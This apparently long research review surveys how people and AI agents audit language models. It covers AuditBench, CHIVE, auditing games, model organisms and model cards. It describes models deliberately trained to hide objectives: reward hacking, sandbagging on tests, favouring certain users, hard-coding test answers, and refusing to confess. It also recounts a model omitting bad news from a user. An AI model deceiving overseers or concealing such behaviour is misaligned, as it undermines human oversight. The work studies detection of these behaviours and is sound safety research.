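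Explanations also do not always have a greater effect on people who know less. In another experiment that Ford and Keane cite, by Sarah Bayer and colleagues (2021), explanations of an AI system's advice increased trust among people who knew the subject but not among people who did not. The experts may have been able to connect the explanations with what they already knew, while the explanations may have meant little to the others. More trust is not necessarily an improvement, and an explanation that means little to a reader may be safer than one she half understands.

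### Varying the delivery as well as the expertise

Some of these studies also compare formats, but few test whether experts and novices respond differently when they have to take a more active part. One small medical experiment tested this with a version of Miller's evaluative AI.

In *Can Less Be More?*, de Vries, Franke and Schrills recruited 11 physicians and 10 medical students in Germany. The participants diagnosed forearm fractures in children and chose treatments, using two systems in random order. One system recommended a diagnosis and a treatment and highlighted the patient data behind them. The other let users propose their own diagnoses and treatments, gave feedback on each, and let them compare several. Neither system contained a working AI model. Doctors had written all the output for 12 real cases, with deliberate errors in three.

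De Vries and colleagues found no significant difference between physicians and students on any measure, and they rejected all their hypotheses. On cases with wrong advice, the difference between the groups was of medium size (d = 0.57) but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.211). They nevertheless write in the abstract that the results suggest only novices tend to over-rely on the less automated system, which would fit the theory of expertise reversal.

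Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The researchers define each score as the result with the recommending system minus the result with the other one. By that definition, students did better on the wrong cases when they received a recommendation. But the note under the results gives positive scores the opposite meaning, which would mean students did better with the less automated system. Similarly, the abstract says physicians felt better able to follow the system's processing of information with less automation, while the discussion says they felt less able to.

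De Vries and colleagues cite a study in which airport security screeners examined X-ray images of cabin baggage with an automated aid. Experts seemed to use the aid to confirm their own hypotheses, while novices based their decisions on it. In another study, data scientists used SHAP in much the same two ways. Because the jobs are so different, the two studies together are better evidence of a general pattern than either alone.

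Experts follow bad advice too. De Vries and colleagues also cite a systematic review by Kate Goddard and colleagues, which found that both experts and novices relied too much on automated recommendations, though novices did so more. Experts who begin with a hypothesis can still go wrong when the hypothesis is mistaken and the system agrees with it.

### Understanding work done by an AI agent

Auditors increasingly have AI agents that can write and run analyses for them. An auditor who uses one needs to understand the agent's work as well as the model under examination. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes and an AI coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The participants included designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists.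 The researchers classified eight as experts and 12 as novices, based on participants' ratings of their own data-science experience and skills.

The data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants needed a substitute. When the researchers gave the agent the whole task in one prompt, it built the substitute from the same measurements that it then used to make predictions. For example, if the agent labels everyone who attends few meetings as having left, and then predicts departures from the number of meetings attended, its model will appear more than 90% accurate without having learned anything about who leaves.

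Experts averaged 51% on five questions about the models they had built, compared with 22% for novices. Only two people, both experts, noticed that their model was circular. Four of seven experts could explain which features their model used, compared with one of ten novices.

Individual scores varied widely. Three of the eight experts scored zero, and three could not say whether the data recorded who had left. One expert handed the work to several agents, did not look at any intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reviewing the result. With so few people and such varied scores, the gap of 29 points has a standard error of about 17, so it could be due to chance. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for later studies to test.

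The experts with little understanding had left most of the work to the agent, while those with a good understanding had broken the task down and questioned the agent's output. Experience seems to have helped only when people used it. However, people with better understanding completed 30% of their notebooks (documents that combine code, results and commentary) on average, compared with 76% for people with poorer understanding. Two designers produced complete notebooks but could answer none of the questions about them. A reviewer who saw only the notebooks would probably have rated theirs among the best.

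People who were more comfortable delegating to AI before the session were more confident in their results, but their notebooks were no better. An auditor's confidence in an AI agent's analysis may therefore reflect her attitude to AI more than the quality of the analysis. Asking her how the agent constructed its measurements would be a better check and would take only a few minutes.

### Expertise reversal, prior belief or less room to improve

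Experts might benefit less from explanations for three different reasons, and each leads to a different prediction:

| Reason | What should happen when an expert receives an explanation |
|---|---|
| Expertise reversal | She does worse than she would with less guidance |
| Prior belief | She accepts the explanation if it agrees with her view and dismisses it if it does not, even when it is right |
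| Less room to improve | She does well with or without it, so she gains little and loses nothing |

The last of these explanations best fits the X-ray study. Radiologists can usually make the diagnosis themselves, so correct advice helps them less. Hong and Roth's stronger AI judge gained less than the weaker one partly for the same reason. But this cannot explain the results of the experts who used SHAP, who got about a quarter of the questions wrong and so had plenty of room to improve.

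Prior beliefs better explain how those experts behaved. They started from hypotheses and often dismissed plots they could have learned from. One said of the explanations, "I try to justify it against my intuition." The baggage screeners' use of their aid and the effect of first impressions on experts' trust also support this explanation. But all of this evidence is about how people worked and how much they trusted a system, and nobody has shown that experts' existing beliefs made them predict a model less accurately.

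These studies provide no good evidence of expertise reversal. To show it, a study would need experts and novices who each tried at least two forms of delivery. The fracture study had this design but was too small to settle the question. Naqvi and colleagues gave everyone SHAP, so they could not tell whether experts would have done better without it. A reversal may still exist among auditors, but the evidence for it comes from experiments with students.

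An experiment could separate the three reasons by using a model whose behaviour surprises experts. They would then have room to improve, and a correct explanation would contradict their expectations. If the explanation improved their predictions, the small gains elsewhere would probably be due to high starting scores. If they rejected it and kept predicting what they had expected, prior belief would be the obstacle. To detect a reversal, the experiment would also need to test whether explanations that agree with what experts already know make their predictions worse.

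## Auditing games and prediction tests with interpretability tools

To see how auditors react to a surprise, researchers need a model with a fault that only they know about. In an auditing game, the organisers create that fault. The game also tests how auditors decide where to look, which most reading experiments leave out. Most recent games use AI agents as auditors.

### How an auditing game works

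In an auditing game, the organisers choose a behaviour, such as flattering every user, and train a model until it reliably behaves that way. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the animals that biologists study in place of people. If the model reveals the behaviour when asked, the organisers train it not to. The auditors receive the model, some tools and a limit on time or effort. They know that the model has a hidden behaviour but not what it is. At the end they describe what they think it is, and a judge checks their answer. To measure how much a tool helps, the organisers run the game with and without it.

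In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such a game with human participants. Teams with different levels of access examined a language model that had learned reward hacking, aiming for a high score in training instead of doing what the developers wanted. The organisers had also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that they succeeded by inspecting the features that a sparse autoencoder found active in the model.

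This is valuable evidence that people can use a list of features to make a discovery. But the teams had several techniques to choose from, and four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it. In another game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025), auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and black-box access was not enough to do this.

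Auditing games with people are also hard to repeat, because auditors are scarce and cannot replay a game once they know the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the model from Marks's game to AI agents to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to many more models.

### AuditBench

AuditBench contains 56 models, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess (14 × 2 × 2 = 56). One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. A third responds to impossible programming problems with code that only returns the expected test answers, and presents this as a complete solution.

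The researchers planted each behaviour by training a model on either chat transcripts that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then collected conversations in which the model confessed and rewrote its replies to remove the confession. They trained some models only to imitate the rewritten replies. They trained others with KTO, a stricter method that also penalised the original confessions, and these models were harder to get to confess.

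The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target model and set the target's instructions. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It audited each model 16 times per configuration, for a total of 896 audits in each.

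This scoring is lenient because it doesn't penalize the agent for nine false guesses. A human auditor who sent a developer ten allegations, nine of them false, would soon lose credibility. The success rates measure how often the agent's shortlist included the right idea, which is not enough for an audit report.

### Which tools helped

Three of the black-box tools change how the agent queries the model. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. With text completion, the model continues raw text without the chat format. The researchers also built an assisted version of each tool, in which a second language model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. The agent can give this second model a hint about what to try.

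| What the agent had besides chat | Found the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | **58.0%** |

The assisted version of text completion raised the agent's success rate by about 23 percentage points, even though plain text completion gave it the same kind of access to the model. How a tool is delivered can evidently matter more than what it can do in principle. Some of the gain probably came from extra queries, since the tools' outputs did not count towards the agent's limit.

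Assisted user sampling was the best way to detect flattery of Anthropic's researchers. When the model had to write users' messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on transcripts. None of the white-box tools helped detect it, and chat alone rarely revealed it.

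White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had only the milder training against confession. On these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. On models that had learned from transcripts and had the same milder training, the rate hardly changed. On models with KTO training, white-box tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on average.

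Activation oracles were among the best tools, outperforming chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of the computation into likely next words, helped little overall. Honesty steering, which adds a direction associated with honest answers to the model's activations, made results worse.

A tool with a low average score can still help a lot in a particular case. One model expressed scepticism of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. For the version that was easiest to audit, the agent found this bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The active features included AI governance and criticism of government systems, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias became clear. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15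 of 16 with either assisted prefilling or assisted text completion.

Of these tools, the summaries of earlier tests are the closest to a document that a human auditor might receive. They came from Petri, an AI agent that turns short instructions into long test conversations. The researchers ran 106 such tests on each model, kept the 50 conversations that Petri rated most concerning or bizarre, and let the auditing agent read summaries or full transcripts. Reading this material changed which behaviours the agent found more than how much it found overall. It recognised a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone, but found an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

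### The tool-to-agent gap

A tool can return accurate evidence about a hidden behaviour without helping the agent find that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often left good tools unused or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. On behaviours that the assisted version reliably exposed in the document-trained models, agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. Agents that could prefill the model's response often started it with words the model would probably have produced anyway.

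Giving an auditor only a query box may therefore help her little in practice. It would be better for the developer to run a broad set of queries beforehand and provide the results with the tool, so that the auditor can add her own. The developer's choice of queries could steer her, but the option to give the helper a hint reduces this problem.

Noisy output also distracted agents from methods that worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Agents with chat alone almost never considered that possibility. With honesty steering, models confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents investigated those confessions.

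The researchers needed several rounds of filtering to reduce noise and make the sparse autoencoders and activation oracles usable. For the sparse autoencoders, they discarded every position in the text where the active features had no common theme. An auditor who did not know this could conclude that there was no signal when the filtering had removed it. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), a study of how tool outputs mislead AI agents, includes instructions for finding outputs that omit how much a tool searched, whether it cut the results short, or whether a figure is an estimate. Interpretability outputs should state these things. For AuditBench's features, the note might read, "These features come from 50 general prompts and one layer of the model. They exclude positions where the active features had no common theme."

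An auditor could also write down her own suspicions and test some of them before opening anyone else's summary. This might prevent the loss of independent exploration that occurred with Petri, although AuditBench did not try it.

Finally, agents failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. For the model that faked solutions to programming problems, the sparse autoencoder returned a directly relevant feature, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries of another model plainly described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but the agents misread this as sycophancy.

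To help with this last step, a tool could present its evidence with several possible explanations and a test for each. The explanations should include competing ones, because agents readily adopted whatever ideas they got from Petri. For the programming feature, the tool might suggest giving the model an impossible problem with a few sample answers, then running its code on other inputs. Code that succeeds only on the samples would support the suspicion. Of these remedies, AuditBench directly compared only assisted and plain querying, so the evidence for the others is indirect.

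### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues, whose work on a misleading pair of parameter names provided the earlier example of counterfactual simulation, tested interpretability tools on behaviours that arose without anyone planting them. They called their method CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

1. A target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
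2. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviours.
3. An investigator agent makes about 10 to 15 edits to each prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

The researchers then turned the experiments into claims that a given edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they left out the cases in between. The false claims were hard to dismiss because each came from an edit that the investigator had thought worth trying.

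A predictor agent read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions, it could also call an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. It could choose what to examine but could not edit the prompt or change the model's activations.

The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The score is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1.

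| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools still didn't help when the researchers repeated the test on a second target model, varied the number of tool calls and the amount of text the predictor could examine, or had another AI model spend a night improving the instructions for each tool. The researchers had helped develop both activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, so they had little reason to want this result.

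### Why the outputs did not help

To predict the effect of an edit, the agent needed to know what caused the behaviour. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For natural-language autoencoders, Karvonen and colleagues checked 479 claims whose edits changed the behaviour and found an explicit statement of the cause for three (0.6%). When they searched the descriptions for every token, the figure rose only to 1.2%, so the agent's choice of where to look was not the main problem.

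The descriptions did contain weaker clues. For 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, a judge found at least one clue supporting the proposed cause. But the agent could already get nearly all of this information from the transcript. Adding the clues to its original predictions improved the score by only 0.001.

Plausible descriptions misled the agent in one case. A user asked what kinds of goals people set on Twitch, a video streaming site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and when the researchers changed that setting, the behaviour disappeared. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The agent concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity, and lowered its estimate that changing the setting would affect the behaviour from 56% to 32%. Without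 the descriptions, the agent had noticed that the name appeared only in the default setting.

The descriptions helped in another case, where Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to stop a compiler from optimising it. The code came from a decompiler, which reconstructs source code from a finished program, and the agent first thought the surrounding decompiler output had caused the mistake. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned only the compiler trick, which suggested a memorised association. The agent correctly raised its estimate from 25% to 72% that Gemma would make the same mistake when shown the code on its own.

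Gains and losses like these cancelled out overall, but with the natural-language autoencoder, the agent was more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour. An auditor who reacted the same way would miss more real causes, even if her overall accuracy stayed the same.

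### When an auditor can simply run the edit

The CHIVE paper acknowledges that an auditor who can query the model can answer its questions by making the edit. She would learn more from a record of the edit and its effect than from a description of activations. An investigation cost only about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model. The test matters more as a stand-in for cases where no clean edit exists, because auditors have less reason to trust a tool in those cases if it fails when its output can be checked.

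The ban on editing also makes the test less like a real audit, in which an auditor might use a tool to decide which edit to try. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tools add much here either. They took the four causes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found with natural-language autoencoders, including the faulty training data behind the Russian replies. They described each behaviour to older language models that could not have read about it, and asked for five possible causes. The models listed the true cause among their first three in at least 60% of attempts on every case.

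These models had an advantage because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and might have made them easier to guess. The comparison also covers only explanations of behaviour someone has already noticed. According to the paper, interpretability tools may still be useful for scanning large numbers of transcripts or finding planted behaviours, as the sparse autoencoder did with the model that opposed AI regulation.

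CHIVE also provides some evidence on explanations in ordinary language. The researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour, then tested whether the explanations helped other AI models predict the effects of edits. Weak predictors benefited, but strong ones became less accurate because the explanations made confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. This resembles the expertise reversal effect, but it may have happened simply because the strong predictors already had better judgement, so following a bad explanation reduced their accuracy more.

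### An audit that finds the flaw and much else

Flaws in a model that predicts a number are easier to define and check than hidden objectives. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, using records from a large clinical trial. They then made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 32 models. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients, by enough to turn a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden step in risk with no medical basis.

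OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could ask the model for predictions on any patients it invented, but could not see the model's internals. The researchers set in advance the rules for judging its reports, and a program applied them.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). Its three runs on each model always gave the same result, so the sample is effectively 24 flawed models, and the plausible range for the detection rate is 80% to 99%. The only flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

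However, Astra also listed an average of 10.0 problems for each flawed model and 17.3 for each clean one. Of the reports that the program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count, or something that affected only some patients. The rest, 15% of all checkable reports, described problems that the researchers could not find in the model.

Ordering the list made it much more usable, since the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also produced a list, and only six of those lists began with a confirmed problem. If one model in ten had a flaw as serious as the planted ones, about nine of every 100 audits would produce a list that began with a serious flaw, and about 79 would produce one that began with a lesser or imaginary problem in a sound model. An overseer who saw only the lists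 would have trouble telling the two kinds apart.

Liu and Yang suggest having the AI propose problems and a program check each one on the model before a person reads the list. Knowing the size of each confirmed problem would also help an overseer decide which ones to pursue. Many of the failed reports described small steps in risk, which are inevitable in some kinds of model. Astra listed an average of 22.5 problems for one such type and 1.5 for ordinary logistic regression.

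Astra's descriptions of the models raise a similar difficulty. Its formulas reproduced the models' predictions more accurately than an analyst's did, but they had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the analyst's. Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician could not take in such a formula at a glance. A program can use it to check a model, but a person would need a shorter account.

Astra's instructions named the three kinds of flaw to look for but did not mention that anyone had planted one. A script written for these flaws found all 24, and none of its reports failed the check. The script had an unfair advantage because the people who wrote it knew what they had planted and gave it a list of established risk factors. Still, when an overseer knows which flaws matter, an ordinary program may be the better tool. The study does not show how well an AI auditor would do without being told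 what kinds of flaw to expect.

### Planted behaviours depend on how they were planted

AuditBench and CHIVE reached different results with some of the same tools. One explanation, from Karvonen and colleagues, is that training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave traces that stand out. If a model has been trained to hide a secret word, for example, the auditor can look for an idea that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation. In an ordinary failure, the cause is often in the prompt itself, as the name "xqc" was, and nothing in the activations looks unusual.

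Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the method of planting a behaviour affects whether an investigator can identify it. They trained small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to favour Italian food, or to mention submarines in any military discussion. For each behaviour, they used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed the behaviour about equally often. An AI investigator then tried to identify the behaviour from an activation oracle's answers.

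The investigator's success depended heavily on the training method, even though the behaviour was about equally frequent across training methods. The investigator was right 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when the researchers instead altered part of the model's ordinary training data, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. For models that learned the behaviour by imitating another model's answers, the success rate was 16.3%. No ranking of the training methods held for every behaviour and tool, so a developer cannot simply apply a standard correction to results from an easy test.

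The best results also generally required a copy of the model from before the behaviour was planted, for the tool to compare with the altered one. Auditors of new commercial models usually don't have one. The study's models were tiny by current standards and their quirks were harmless, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger systems.

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that planting a behaviour can also make a test too hard, because narrow training sometimes damages a model's general abilities. Two of Szablewski's cake models stated the false facts equally often, but one also got stuck repeating itself in ordinary conversation. Across 19 of these models, the logit lens tended to reveal more about the planted behaviour in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool that fails on a damaged model might therefore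 work on a healthy one.

The relationship was less consistent in models that Wang and colleagues trained to show bias in medical decisions. Among models biased by patients' race, those with better medical knowledge revealed more about the bias, while among models biased by gender, those with better conversational ability revealed less. These are only correlations, but they make it hard to say whether a particular test is too easy or too hard.

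AuditBench's results varied in the same way. Averaged across tools, agents found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest, where no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Much of assisted text completion's lead came from models trained on documents, which may reproduce those documents when they continue raw text. Auditors should therefore not treat the tool's 58.0% success rate as their chance of finding a fault in a deployed model. Developers who quote such a figure should also say how the behaviours were planted and give the rate for the hardest group.

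### AI investigators and human auditors

The three causes of the tool-to-agent gap probably apply to people too. In earlier experiments, people skipped explanations, misread charts and adopted ideas suggested by a tool. The effects could be much larger or smaller for people, though. An agent can read 50 summaries in moments, while a person might need an afternoon. In Liu and Yang's study, every run was an independent session, but a person who audited 32 models would learn from the first few and could get tired.

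Explanations that help an AI may not help people as much. Hong and Roth found that their AI judges gained far more than their volunteers did. CHIVE's negative result, however, could understate the benefit to people. Its predictors already did well from the transcript alone, so a person who understood less of the transcript might learn more from a description of the activations, though they might also be easier to mislead.

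Whether the investigator is a person or an AI agent can also affect which tools get built. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) argues that interpretability research has long designed models for human readers and should now design them for AI agents as well. If developers keep whatever raises an agent's score, they may end up with outputs that demand more patience than human readers have. An AI auditor may also share the blind spots of the model it examines, a concern practitioners raised in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study of people who audit with AI assistance.

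None of these studies gave people and agents the same models, tools and time. The closest comparison comes from a model that both Marks's teams and Bricken's agents audited, but only four human teams took part. AuditBench's models are public and cover 14 behaviours, so one person could play several auditing games without knowing which behaviour to expect next. Even a small trial could show whether assisted querying also works best for people, and whether they too find less after reading a summary of earlier tests.

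## What model cards and system cards contain, and what readers can do with them

For most outside auditors, the model card or system card that a developer publishes with a model is the fullest summary of the model's earlier tests. Readers have to find the relevant passage, sometimes in more than 200 pages, and then understand it. Several research teams have measured what developers put into these documents, but few have observed people using them.

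### From a short form to a long report

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document with fixed headings, including intended use, training data, test results, ethical considerations and caveats. One of their main aims was to get developers to report results separately for different groups of people. Suppose a model is right in 95% of 900 test cases from one group and 45% of 100 cases from another. Its overall accuracy is 90%, and a reader who sees only that figure will not know that the model is wrong in more than half of the cases from the smaller group.

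*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, later adopted the model card format. A Hugging Face card is a text file with a header that software can read. The standard template has sections on bias, risks and limitations, but developers can leave them out.

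System cards came from the argument that many risks depend on how a company uses a model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, compares a model to an engine that cannot go anywhere without the rest of the car. A system card should therefore also describe the filters, interfaces and monitoring around the model.

Companies use the name "system card" for very different documents. Meta has published 22 system cards that explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show them. OpenAI and Anthropic use the name for technical reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Microsoft publishes similar information as "transparency notes", and Google relies on model cards and separate safety documents. An overseer comparing suppliers cannot expect their documents to share the same headings.

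Anthropic's system cards have become especially long. The Claude Opus 4.6 card, from February 2026, has 212 pages (*Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, 2026), and the Opus 4.7 card, from April, has 232 (All Things How, *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*). At two minutes a page, the Opus 4.7 card would take nearly eight hours to read.

A long system card can include evidence that a short card would omit. *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes, on pages 75 to 80, the most concerning example of deception that Anthropic had seen during training. Testers gave the model invented search results about a scandal at Anthropic. The user could not see these results, and the model sometimes left the bad news out of its answer. An auditor could build a similar test from that description.

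Some experienced readers want long system cards. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, calls Anthropic's cards "giant doorstops" but found OpenAI's shorter one stingy by comparison. An operator with one question about one product may prefer something shorter. She can start with the executive summary, although test conditions matter there too. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests in coding and computer-use tests less often than any other model the company evaluated. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production. An operator can see from the result how much depends on the safeguards, but not how often her own product will comply with such a request.

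### What developers leave out

Most model cards are much shorter than Anthropic's. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) looked for cards for 1,000 popular models on Hugging Face and found 993. Of the 926 in English, only 231 (25%) contained at least 1,000 words of description.

Model cards tend to lack the information an auditor most needs. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often neglected the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation.

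Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on the site as of 11 January 2026. Anyone can download such a model, alter it and build it into a product, so its card may be the only information that the people responsible for its later use get from the original developer.

| What the developer provided | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
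| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The 75.2% figure probably overstates how useful the cards are. Chae and colleagues searched for keywords on topics such as information security (found in 288 cards) and harmful bias (183). In a keyword count, the sentence "this model may generate harmful content" counts much the same as a table of test results. Chae and colleagues complain that developers often stop at such disclaimers, without describing how they tested the model, what went wrong or what kind of attack defeats its safety training.

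Developers also rarely disclose in any standard way how other models influenced theirs. Many train a new model on text that an older model wrote or answers it preferred. If the older model refuses too little, the new one may inherit the fault, and an auditor who does not know about the connection has no reason to look for that fault. Chae and colleagues propose a separate "safety card" that would cover a model's ancestry, the source of its safety training and the results of operational tests.

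Even a clear statement of forbidden uses may have no legal force. Many developers release models under standard open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, which grant broad rights to use and modify them. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, but its cards and licences do not mention it. A company that reads only the card would not learn of the restrictions, and Chae and colleagues doubt that a court would enforce them.

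Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of governance-related keywords in its card (R² below 0.01, meaning downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation). The identity of the developer mattered much more. A popular model has more users who could complain about gaps, but demand from users does not seem to have produced fuller cards, at least among these 500 models.

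Companies that sell access to closed models also disclose less than they could. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score the largest developers on 100 questions for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In the 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and what happened after release. Part of the fall may be because the researchers added harder topics and new companies. The index measures only whether a company has disclosed information, which readers may still be unable to use.

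*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compares model cards with what experts on AI ethics think they should contain. It draws 43 requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies of cards, and ten actual cards. Earlier studies had praised five of the ten cards, and the other five belonged to models that were popular at the time. All ten included some information about the quality of the data, training or results. Six included some assessment of the risks of using the model, and one gave details of an audit. None explained how the developers protected the model from outside attack.

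Ten cards are too few for precise percentages, and half were deliberately chosen because they were better than usual. But in both this sample and Liang's much larger one, developers covered a model's training more consistently than its limitations.

### Experts and analysts read a model card

A complete card could still be useless to its readers. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 30 people for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) as they worked through cards for one language model, which does sentiment analysis (sorting sentences into positive and negative).

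The first ten participants were experts in AI ethics, language models, machine learning or auditing. They looked at a standard card, an automatic report on how well the model performed on different kinds of sentences, and a mock-up of an interactive card. All ten doubted that an analyst without training in machine learning would understand the cards or know what to do with the information. All ten thought the standard card had too much text to skim. Six called jargon a key failing of every version, and three said even students in the field struggle with terms such as precision and recall.

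The researchers then tested these doubts with 20 analysts who used machine-learning models at work but had no formal training in the subject. Half programmed every week, and the rest rarely or never did. After exploring the standard card, eight of the 20 could not correctly explain what the model did. Four of the eight thought it sorted text in some general way but could not predict what its output would look like. One mistook the training data for the model. Three of the analysts who explained the model correctly said they were guessing.

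The card was partly to blame, because readers had to combine information from two cards to learn that the developers had made the model by further training a smaller copy of an older one. Auditors now face the same problem on a larger scale, because many open-weight models descend from several others.

Some analysts also had trouble with familiar words. One analyst with some technical knowledge took "bias" to mean a statistical fault in how a model fits its data, and did not connect it with discrimination. A glossary would help only readers who noticed they needed it. Another analyst asked how she was supposed to know which uses were unintended, although the card had a section on the subject.

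These analysts were choosing a model for their own work and had little patience. One said he would give up after 30 to 40 seconds if he had to work hard to find what he needed. An auditor has more time and a stronger reason to persist, but a risk officer who receives a system card among many documents may behave more like the analysts. A card for a simple sentence classifier is also far easier to read than one for a model that writes code and operates a computer.

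### A fixed format or an interactive one

For the analysts, Crisan and colleagues built a working interactive card. The first part was a short overview in plain language, with technical details that opened on request. In the second part, people could type their own sentences, upload data or see how the model performed on sentences that mentioned a particular group. The card showed a warning when a group had too few examples for a reliable result.

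Eighteen of the 20 analysts found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. But everyone saw the standard card first, so they already knew something about the model by the time they saw the interactive one, and the researchers had demonstrated only the interactive card. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to predict the model's answers using either card. The study is good evidence that the standard card confused people, but much weaker evidence that analysts learned from the interactive card how the model behaves.

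Much of the improvement may not have come from interaction. Thirteen analysts praised the layout and six praised the language, and Crisan and colleagues point out that developers could add the warnings, summaries and visual cues to an ordinary card. Four analysts found the interactive card overwhelming. The two groups of analysts differed only slightly, so programming experience does not seem to have made the standard card much easier.

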